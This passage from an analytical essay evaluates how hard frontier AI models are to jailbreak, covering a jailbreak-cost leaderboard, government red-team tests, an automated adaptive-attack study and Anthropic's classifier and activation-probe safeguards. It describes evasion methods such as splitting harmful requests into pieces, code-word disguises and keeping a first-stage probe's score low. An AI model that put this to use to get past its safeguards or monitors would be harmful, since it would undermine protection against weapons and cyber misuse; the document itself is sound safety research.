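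As an invented example, suppose a query costs 10 cents, a fifth of the candidates pass the screen, W is 50 out of 1,000, and R is 2. The attacker spends an average of 27 queries, or 2.70 dollars, on each candidate and expects to need 20 candidates, for a total of 54 dollars. The correction for similarity doubles this to 108 dollars.

It isn't clear that R belongs in the formula. If 5% of the attacks in a pool work, someone drawing at random needs 20 draws on average to find one that works, whether or not the working attacks are alike. Similarity matters more once the developer starts fixing weaknesses, since one fix may stop many similar attacks. Including R makes every model look somewhat harder to break than it would be for the attacker the formula describes.

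The table gives the published estimates. The figures in brackets are the costs for an attacker who skips the screen and runs the full test on every candidate.

| Expected cost of one universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 ($719) | $307 ($3,300) | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
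| Radiological and nuclear | $136 ($838) | $393 ($2,800) | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 ($925) | $316 ($1,900) | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 ($954) | $581 ($6,200) | over $14,200 |

The cost of breaking a safeguard depends heavily on whether attackers screen their candidate jailbreaks. FAR.AI labels a safeguard "strong" if breaking it costs more than 5,000 dollars. Gemini's protection against cyber misuse would count as strong if attackers never screened their candidates, but would cost only 581 dollars to break if they did. Which domain is weakest also depends on how cost is measured. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok, at 24 dollars per jailbreak, but by the other method cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken.

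The researchers varied their assumptions to test how much the results would change. With screens of between 1 and 30 requests, the median cost across the five domains ranged from 122 to 323 dollars for Grok and from 285 to 979 dollars for Gemini. Grok was always cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini, and the two resistant models always cost far more than either. Oddly, the estimated cost falls when the researchers require a more reliable jailbreak, partly because confirming a higher success rate takes fewer queries. A real attacker would surely find a more reliable jailbreak harder to develop. The figures are therefore useful for ranking the four models, but not for predicting what an attacker would actually pay.

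### What it means to find none

If a share p of all possible attacks works, the chance that n random attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest share still reasonably compatible with finding no successful attack is the p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the share that works could still be as high as 0.3%.

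In a space of 100 million combinations, a limit of 0.3% allows for anywhere from zero to 300,000 working jailbreaks. The limit is rough, partly because FAR.AI sampled evenly across the core strategies instead of giving every combination the same chance. It also covers only combinations of these 67 techniques. The expert's 500 failed attacks can't lower the limit, because the expert did not choose them at random, but they are a good reason to think the true share is well below it.

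At the upper limit of 0.3%, universal jailbreaks would be 21 times rarer on the resistant models than on Grok, where 6.3% of random attacks worked, and six times rarer than on Gemini. Taking the rates for Grok and Gemini as measured, these are the smallest possible gaps. They are much smaller than the "over a hundredfold" difference in cost that FAR.AI reports.

The bound of 14,200 dollars comes from the same rule. If no attack succeeds, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set W to 3, the largest number of successes that could plausibly have gone unseen. They say they are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least 14,200 dollars.

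But the same figure appears in all twelve cells where FAR.AI found no jailbreak, including Grok's and Gemini's biology cells. A bound calculated from each model's own costs should vary, because the companies charge different prices and their models write answers of different lengths. For Grok, the random search cost about 3,700 dollars and took at least 40,000 queries, or at most about 9 cents per query. At that price, with the full 103 queries for every candidate, the formula gives a bound of 3,000 to 5,000 dollars, depending on whether the pool includes the expert's attacks. The published figure is therefore probably a common cap that FAR.AI applied to every model.

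Screening should lower the bound as well. An attacker who drops failures after 8 queries spends about a thirteenth as much on each one as an attacker who always runs 103. If no candidates pass the screen, the formula as printed would lower the bound from $14,200 to about $1,100. Yet the report gives $14,200 for both attackers. That bound seems to assume that every candidate is tested in full, whereas the attacker in the main estimate screens candidates first.

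In either case, the bound measures the amount of testing, not the strength of the model. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks and all had failed, the bound would have doubled without any change to the safeguards. A model that falls to one random attack in 2,000 has about a 60% chance of withstanding all 1,000 in the sample, and it would then get the same bound as an unbreakable model. The "hundredfold" comparison also sets this bound for the resistant models against the simple average for Grok. By the second method alone, the bound is 69 to 139 times the cost of breaking Grok, depending on the domain, and 24 to 46 times the cost of breaking Gemini.

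### Weak points in the design

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, so its results cover only attackers who don't learn from the model's replies. FAR.AI says it meant to set a minimum. That reasonably justifies the failing grades it gave Grok and Gemini, since easier attacks worked on both. The results don't show that the other two models are secure, and FAR.AI doesn't claim that they are.

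To check the automatic judge, five members of FAR.AI's staff, none of them specialists in the subjects, labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge agreed with the final labels 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed jailbreaks at that rate for every attack, an attack that truly worked on 75% of requests would score about 58% and fall short of the threshold. To reach it, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests.

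The zeros in biology deserve less confidence than the others, because the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks there, and an attack that worked on 80% of the requests might not have counted as universal. The zeros are still evidence, because the judge probably misses mostly borderline answers, and a strong attack produces fewer of those. If the judge missed all kinds of jailbreaks equally often, even a perfect attack would score only about 67% in biology and never count as universal. The same would be true in explosives, where the judge missed 27%, but FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks there for both Grok and Gemini. It had also found ten in biology for Grok 4.3.

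Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that the comparison holds because the error rates are similar across models. They add that any universal jailbreak in such dangerous domains is a reason to improve the safeguards. The error rates are similar for Gemini and Grok 4.3, where the judge missed 24.7% and 23.0% of successful jailbreaks. The claim can't be checked for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the final labels include no successful jailbreaks of them. The sample also came mostly from older models and included only one of the four headline models, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

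The labels are open to dispute. In the first round, the staff marked five answers from GPT-5.5 as jailbroken, while the judge had marked none of them. Reviewers who did not know the earlier verdicts then rechecked the five and decided that none was a jailbreak. They may well have been right, but they rechecked only answers on which the staff and the judge had disagreed, so any mistake that both had made stayed in the data.

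Even so, errors of this size could hardly hide a weakness like Grok's. The staff read 100 randomly chosen answers from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 and, after the second look, found no jailbreaks. The judge would have overlooked a universal jailbreak only if it had missed a large share of the harmful answers from a single attack. That might have happened with a few borderline attacks, but it is very unlikely to have happened with hundreds.

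The models also ran at different reasoning levels. FAR.AI set Grok and Gemini to "high", their highest setting. It ran the first stage for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at "medium", because both had done well in a pilot, and planned to retest any surviving attack at "high". Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this choice should have put the resistant models at a disadvantage. But Nolan (2025), in *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, reported on a study from Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford that suggests the opposite. If that applied here, the lower setting might have helped Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, their predecessors ran at the second-highest level available from the start and also had no universal jailbreaks, so the setting probably doesn't explain the result.

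Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The checklists came from answers written by the jailbroken DeepSeek model, so a high score shows that an answer has similar content to DeepSeek's, which may have been wrong. FAR.AI cites research by Zhu and colleagues in which the strongest model lost little accuracy when jailbroken, and argues that the gap between the models is too wide for errors in the answers to matter. But Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, while the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test worked on Grok and Gemini. Some of the 697 successes may have produced confident but wrong answers. Checking for correctness could only make Grok and Gemini look less dangerous, and would not change the zeros for the other two models.

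Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because FAR.AI withholds the working attacks for safety reasons. It offers an unredacted report to governments, developers and established security researchers on request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose that FAR.AI tests models before release for many frontier developers, and it also works with government safety institutes. Its clients may therefore include companies that it ranks, and it would benefit if governments adopted its standard. These interests are no reason to think that it altered the counts, but the counts would be more convincing if a second group got similar results with its own attacks and judge.

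### The Minimal Standard and later editions

A model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably get usable help with CBRNE weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the Standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

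FAR.AI based the Standard on defences that leading developers already use, so it is reasonable to demand that their competitors meet it, since they can't say that nobody knows how. For the same reason, it is a poor measure of the leaders. A developer could also pass by training its model against these 67 techniques and little else. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks, defences and models advance, which would make this harder. It advises developers to test the techniques in combination. Gleave says that almost none of them works alone, so a company that tried them one at a time could easily conclude that its model was safe when it wasn't.

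FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release and to add a section on open-weight models, but it does not appear to have published a second edition. The July results are already out of date for at least two of the four companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses different attacks and measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical misuse, it reports 5.7% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

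## How the resistant models fare against attackers who adapt

FAR.AI used only static attacks, and a defence can block a fixed set of attacks without removing the weakness they exploit. Security researchers therefore want testers to know how a defence works, so that they can target its weakest part, and to revise their attacks based on how it responds.

Research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, shows why. By 2014 researchers knew that changes to a picture's pixels too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Many groups then published defences that stopped the known attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them disrupted the calculation that attackers used to choose which pixels to change, but left the classifier's underlying mistakes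 in place. The three researchers found ways round the disruption and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later Carlini and other colleagues broke thirteen more defences, although their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. In 2025 researchers tried adaptive attacks on published defences for language models and got past most of them.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI worked on this problem for a decade and long expected attackers to win, but he now thinks jailbreaks are different. An attacker can fool an image classifier by causing a single wrong label, whereas getting detailed help with a weapon requires the model to understand a harmful aim and go along with it through a long answer, without any monitor noticing. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders who use the right technologies now seem to have the advantage on this kind of request.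 He is less hopeful about dual-use requests, because a developer can't simply refuse them all.

### The British government's tests

Much of the public evidence on adaptive attacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff pose as attackers and report their findings to developers. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

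Jailbreaks had become much harder to find, though, at least for some systems. In one test, an expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known flaw. It worked 98% of the time. On a system released six months later, finding one took an expert more than seven hours and required a new, more complex method, which worked 89% of the time. The AI Security Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

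The fortyfold rise comes from one attack on each of two unnamed systems, which may belong to different companies. Ten minutes is roughly how long it takes to look up a trick and apply it, so fixing known flaws could account for much of the increase. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies says the institute's team came up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. With only its earlier skills, the team would presumably have needed more than seven hours.

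The time needed to break a model also varies widely between models of about the same age. For biological misuse, one provider's model took 30 minutes to break and another's took 5 hours. On a single model, biological misuse took 5 hours and other harmful requests took 10 minutes. Similarly, FAR.AI found that Grok and Gemini resisted its attacks only in biology.

The AI Security Institute thinks these differences depend mostly on how much effort companies put into their safeguards. It compared models' scores on a test of graduate-level science with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. The science scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). If resistance came automatically with general ability, that would be a problem for premise 2. This result is some evidence that it doesn't, but not strong evidence, because the competition involved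 AI agents in many different situations, and the safeguards against biological misuse may behave differently. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that the separate model monitoring it cannot.

The institute does not appear to have published a more recent time for biology. Its main results from 2026 concern cyber misuse of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's fixed attacks had produced no universal jailbreak of either model. The Decoder reports that the institute's testers took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the testers could not verify how well the final version worked.

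GPT-5.6 did no better. OpenAI reports that the testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, and the model seemed to keep its full ability while jailbroken. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launching the model, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

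These testers had help that a real attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that reviews suspicious conversations, and, immediately after each attempt, how the classifiers had labelled it. An outsider sees only that the answer has stopped. Knowing which safeguard caught an attempt, and why, makes the next one much easier to design, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. But the test is still informative, because a company can't count on keeping the details of its safeguards secret.

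FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,200 for the cost of a universal jailbreak does not apply to attackers like these. Even at $500 an hour, the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $3,000, not counting the attackers' years of practice.

Blocking each jailbreak that testers report has the same weakness as a static test. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that, with the safeguards running, let an attacker solve 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of exercises on software vulnerabilities. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, an attacker using the same jailbreak could solve none of them, but this is little evidence of how the new safeguards would handle a different attack. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. Zhu and colleagues had found large losses in performance when they adapted old jailbreaks to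 agents, but this result suggests that a better-designed jailbreak can avoid those losses. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

The AI Security Institute does not appear to have published a comparable result for Fable 5. Anthropic was still saying in June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos, according to Willison (2026), and it described the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict its models as narrow. Outside checks on such statements may become rarer. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. Three days later the institute published a study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it covered the model's unauthorised actions in simulations, not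 jailbreaks.

### An automated attacker against three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an automated study, provides some public evidence on Fable 5. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 against attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests, which it calls intents, in ten categories including hate speech, fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. The attacker was an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

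Franco used two types of attack on all three models. In the first, an adaptive search, the attacking model revised each request over up to three rounds based on the target's replies. The second was not adaptive, because the attacking model rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without using the target's replies. A scoring model picked out apparent successes, which five models from different companies then judged. An answer counted as a jailbreak if at least four of the five rated it harmful.

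| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

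Franco also tried six fixed disguises on every request to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Against Opus 4.8, they succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts, so they broke at most 1% of the requests, while adaptive search broke 8.5%. Testing only the disguises would have made the model look much safer than it was. Against both Fable models, slightly more than half of the search's successes came in the first round, before it could learn from the model's replies. Wording an attack to suit each request therefore evidently helps a good deal even without adaptation.

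FAR.AI tested for universal jailbreaks, meaning single fixed attacks that work on most requests in a domain. Franco measured how many requests an attacker can get answered by writing a new attack for each one. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Opus 4.8 in any domain, but Franco's adaptive search got harmful answers to 11.4% of the cybersecurity requests. For the same reason, Franco's successes against Fable 5 don't show that it has a universal jailbreak.

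Most of Franco's categories lie outside the areas that Anthropic defends most heavily. Cybersecurity is an exception, and there the adaptive search succeeded on only 0.6% of requests to Fable 5 and 1.1% of those to Fable 5.1. This is the study's best evidence that the Fable models' resistance goes beyond recognising known jailbreaks, but it is limited because a program that stops after three rounds is a much weaker attacker than a team of experts.

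Fable 5.1 did worst overall, mainly because of one-shot persuasion, which accounted for 564 of the 856 additional jailbreaks it suffered compared with Fable 5 over both attacks. Its highest jailbreak rates over both attacks were on requests about psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%), subjects on which an attacker can easily pose as a researcher or a compliance officer. Fable 5 also gave empty replies more often, and these can't be harmful. This explains much of the difference under adaptive search, where the rates without empty replies are 12.1% for Fable 5.1 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Under persuasion, the difference remains more than tenfold even without them.

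An empty reply still counts as a failed attack. If Anthropic's filters produced the empty replies, the filters worked as intended, though they may also block harmless questions. Franco sent no harmless requests, so the study can't show how much of Fable 5's advantage came from over-refusal.

The comparison between the two Fable models has another weakness, which is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer attacking model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks about equally, and says that the gap under adaptive search is "exactly zero" once empty replies are left out. The study's own figures for that comparison are 12.1% and 9.7%, so the gap is small but not zero. A better attacker might also not help both attacks equally, because skilful writing might matter more when there is only one chance to persuade.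 Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

It is safer to conclude that Fable 5 was the most resistant of the three, because it had the lowest rate of successful attacks however many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes were enough to count an attack as successful, and better if three or more were required. People checked only small samples of the answers. The rates may also be higher than they would be for Anthropic's actual products, because Franco did not model safeguards such as output filters and account monitoring. Still, the results are a good reason to test every new version. Adaptive search on child safety succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5 (5.5% compared with 10.2%), but Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak on most other subjects.

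### How much effort a determined expert needs

Gleave estimates that finding a universal jailbreak of models like Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol takes "order of weeks". He told The Cognitive Revolution that this is "challenging but doable" for a persistent expert with good resources. The estimate comes from FAR.AI's experience, but Gleave gave no count of attempts or hours. The British testers needed only hours for GPT-5.6. Their inside information may explain part of the difference. TheKind of misuse may also matter, since their jailbreaks were all for cyber misuse and Gleave did not give separate figures for each domain.

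An attacker who finds a jailbreak may not be able to use it for long. Gleave compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that attackers discover before the maker knows about them. An attacker can exploit a zero-day quietly for some time, but heavy use attracts attention and the maker fixes it. A developer that notices a jailbreak can often block it quickly by retraining a separate classifier, which is faster and cheaper than retraining a large model. Some jailbreaks also trigger monitoring that gets the attacker's account banned, though Gleave thinks attackers can get round bans fairly easily. These measures limit large-scale misuse more than they limit someone who needs only a few answers.

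The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 in every round. Premise 1, that some deployed models resist serious attempts, therefore holds for that model only in the weaker sense that finding such a jailbreak takes more resources than many attackers have. People who copy tricks from the internet or combine them at random will probably fail, and so will most small groups without a jailbreaking specialist. Gleave doubts that current safeguards are enough against a state or a very well-funded criminal gang, and the British results suggest that a skilled team that learned how the safeguards worked might need much less time than the weeks he estimates. Fable 5 may be harder to break than GPT-5.6, but the public evidence for this is mostly Anthropic's own statements and a test with an automated attacker that stopped after three rounds.

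## Classifiers and probes around the model

Premise 2 is that if some models really are hard to jailbreak, identifiable defences are the reason. The best-documented candidate is Constitutional Classifiers, a system Anthropic described in January 2025. Anthropic has rebuilt the system several times since, and still trains Fable 5's biology classifier the same way.

### From written rules to a working filter

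The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English about what the classifier should block and allow. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The published constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, making or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. It comes with a much longer list of harmless subjects, including the chemistry of cooking, batteries and school experiments. Without this list, a classifier could easily learn to block chemistry in general.

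A language model turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic used a version of Claude without refusal training to write requests in every category, forbidden and allowed, and then answer them. Another model removed any refusals from the answers. Software then translated the examples, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, often making several changes at once. Anthropic also gave a model descriptions of known techniques and had it invent new attacks. Bad examples can make the classifier worse, so the company recommends checking that each invented attack works on an unprotected model.

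The classifiers are small language models that Anthropic trained further on these examples. The first version had one for inputs and one for outputs. The output classifier's task is harder because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate goes above a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

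A classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it can stop the answer too late, after the user has seen harmful text. To measure how often this happens, Anthropic collected 10,000 answers that the model gave under attack and cut each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17% of the total), the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

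### The first version under attack

In the 2025 bug bounty, 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 each. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard, but nine got at least seven such answers. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report got more than five answers.

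Many of the high-scoring answers were probably less useful than their scores indicated. Some attackers reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored well because of their length. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered. The classifier had worked correctly, but a real attacker could still have exploited the error.

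This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. That increase in refusals was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance. The later version guarded only against chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the improved method to a constitution that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

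In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question put in about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. Contestants received automatic marks for their answers, which a real attacker wouldn't get, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker could continue for longer than a week.

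Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several universal jailbreaks that the American and British government institutes found in its classifiers. The testers had unprotected versions of the models to practise on, documents about the safeguards, and the classifiers' scores as they worked. They also built a program that improved a weak attack step by step until it became an effective universal jailbreak. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one of the findings because it decided that blocking the specific attack wasn't enough.

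### Judging the request and the answer together

By January 2026 Anthropic had identified two general weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces for the model to put back together, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that read only the answer. Both methods made the model less accurate. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The difference in accuracy between the two attacks worried the company, because it suggested that someone could find a third that reduced accuracy even less.

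The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the answer against it as the model writes. This helps when, for example, a user tells the model to use "flavouring" as a code word, because the answer on its own looks like a harmless passage about food flavourings. Anthropic didn't need any new training, because its existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But a larger model now checked the answers, so the system used about 50% more compute than the separate input and output classifiers.

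To save money, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front, which gave the two-stage system described earlier. The cheap classifier can afford to raise many false alarms, since a false alarm only leads to a second check. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e of the traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is:

C = c₁ + e × c₂

The first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Taking c₂ as 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half of what running the second stage on everything would use. Anthropic reports a larger saving, a 5.4-fold reduction from the original exchange classifier, because it also switched to newer models and more efficient software.

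The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%. Even if no traffic went to the second stage, the total would fall by only 23%, so any large further reduction had to come from the first stage.

### A probe on the model's activations

A probe uses activations that the main model has already computed and would otherwise discard. Anthropic's probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For token t, the score is

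z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers at that token, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training sets W and b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score to a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%.

Running the probe takes very little computing. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about eight billion.

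Single tokens can produce freak scores, so during training Anthropic averages each score with the 15 before it:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2. On its own, the 8 would mean that the exchange is almost certainly harmful. The average of all 16 scores is about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that weights recent tokens most, because this requires storing only one number.

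The training examples present another difficulty, which is that each label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns to nerve agents and the other to pesticide safety. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Anthropic avoids this by giving each token's error a weight in training:

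w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all tokens)

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Anthropic set it to 1. If an exchange had only three tokens, with average scores of −3, −3 and 3, the last token would get 99.5% of the weight. The probe is therefore barely penalised for rating the harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a high weight, which is appropriate because a single false alarm can cut off an answer when the probe is in use.

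Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges by human attackers whose work was not in the training data. It set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a standard collection of conversations. The probe let about 1.4% of the attacks through, which was better than the first-stage classifier, which uses little compute, and almost as good as the classifier that uses much more. It did worse when it used fewer layers, or when the researchers left out the averaging or the weighting. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, which a scientist would notice even if the overall refusal rate stayed the same.

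In the final system the probe screens everything. When its score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, for example, the result is −0.25, so a classifier score that strongly indicates a harmless exchange can outweigh a probe score that moderately indicates a harmful one. The combination did better in tests than either part alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic chose the best weights for each pair of classifiers using the same attacks it reported results on. This inflates the figures slightly, though equal weights did almost as well.

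Since the probe uses almost no compute, c₁ is close to zero and the formula reduces to e × c₂. On a month of real traffic the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges for the second stage, which gives 0.055. This is about an eighth of the 0.43 for the earlier two-stage system, and it matches the saving Anthropic reports. The compute needed depends almost entirely on how often the probe flags an exchange, so a service used mainly by biologists would probably need more.

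In the two-stage design, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first-stage probe flags, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score low avoids it entirely. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of attacks and the second misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the whole system misses m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂. With miss rates of 2% and 3%, that is about 5%, which is worse than either stage alone. The designers therefore have to make the first stage very sensitive and let the second clear most of what it flags. In the final system, only about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe sent to the second stage would have ended in a refusal.

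Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues, as Timm and colleagues do, that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers. That is plausible, but the test on recorded exchanges doesn't show it, because the people who wrote the attacks in them were not trying to get past this probe.

The company has since found another way to reuse the main model's work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each of Claude's answers, to assess how safe the conversation was. The model has already processed the conversation, so it only has to write a few more words. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. These percentages measure agreement with another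 classifier, which may itself be wrong. A false-positive rate of 1% would be too high for blocking answers but is acceptable for choosing which conversations to review. Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

### Results for each version

The table compares the four systems Anthropic tested for its 2026 study. The first is Anthropic's reconstruction of the 2025 design. As before, high-risk vulnerabilities are attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

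| System | Computing cost of the safeguards (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
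| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The costs are relative to the 2025 design, so the 3.5 means that the final system costs 3.5% as much as that design, or about 29 times less. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The same classifier would add a higher percentage to the cost of running a small model. The "40x" reduction in the study's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, which was the most expensive version.

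The final system refuses 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% Anthropic measured when it ran its reconstruction of the older design on real traffic, but slightly more than the two versions before it. Anthropic says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals that a chemical-weapons classifier caused in a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that a classifier for several kinds of weapon would have refused.

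The final system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Anthropic says no attack got answers to all eight questions "comparable in detail to an undefended model". The result is a little stronger than that, because the bar in the full text was only half the detail for every question, and attackers still failed to reach it. But one attack, which took 30 hours to find, got more than five answers. It must have got six or seven, and six out of eight meets FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak. Eight questions are too few to show how the attack would do across a whole domain, for which FAR.AI used 72. Still, because thresholds differ, one company could report no universal jailbreak where another might have reported one.

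The claim also covers only the bounty's participants, and experts outside it had already broken the two-stage system. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search described earlier, also gets past the classifiers on three Claude models.

In 2025 Anthropic estimated how much it matters if an attacker gets most of the answers, using a simple calculation for someone following a process with many steps. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. The best attacker in the first bounty got full answers to six of the ten questions, so the company assumed full answers 60% of the time and half-detailed ones otherwise. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 8% with an unprotected AI model to about 1 in 470,000 with a protected one. Over five steps, it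 falls only from 77% to 27%. The calculation assumes that the attacker can't go back and correct a failed step, which Anthropic admits is unrealistic. If it is roughly right, classifiers that let some answers through protect well against long projects but much less well against short ones.

### Whether the classifiers are the cause

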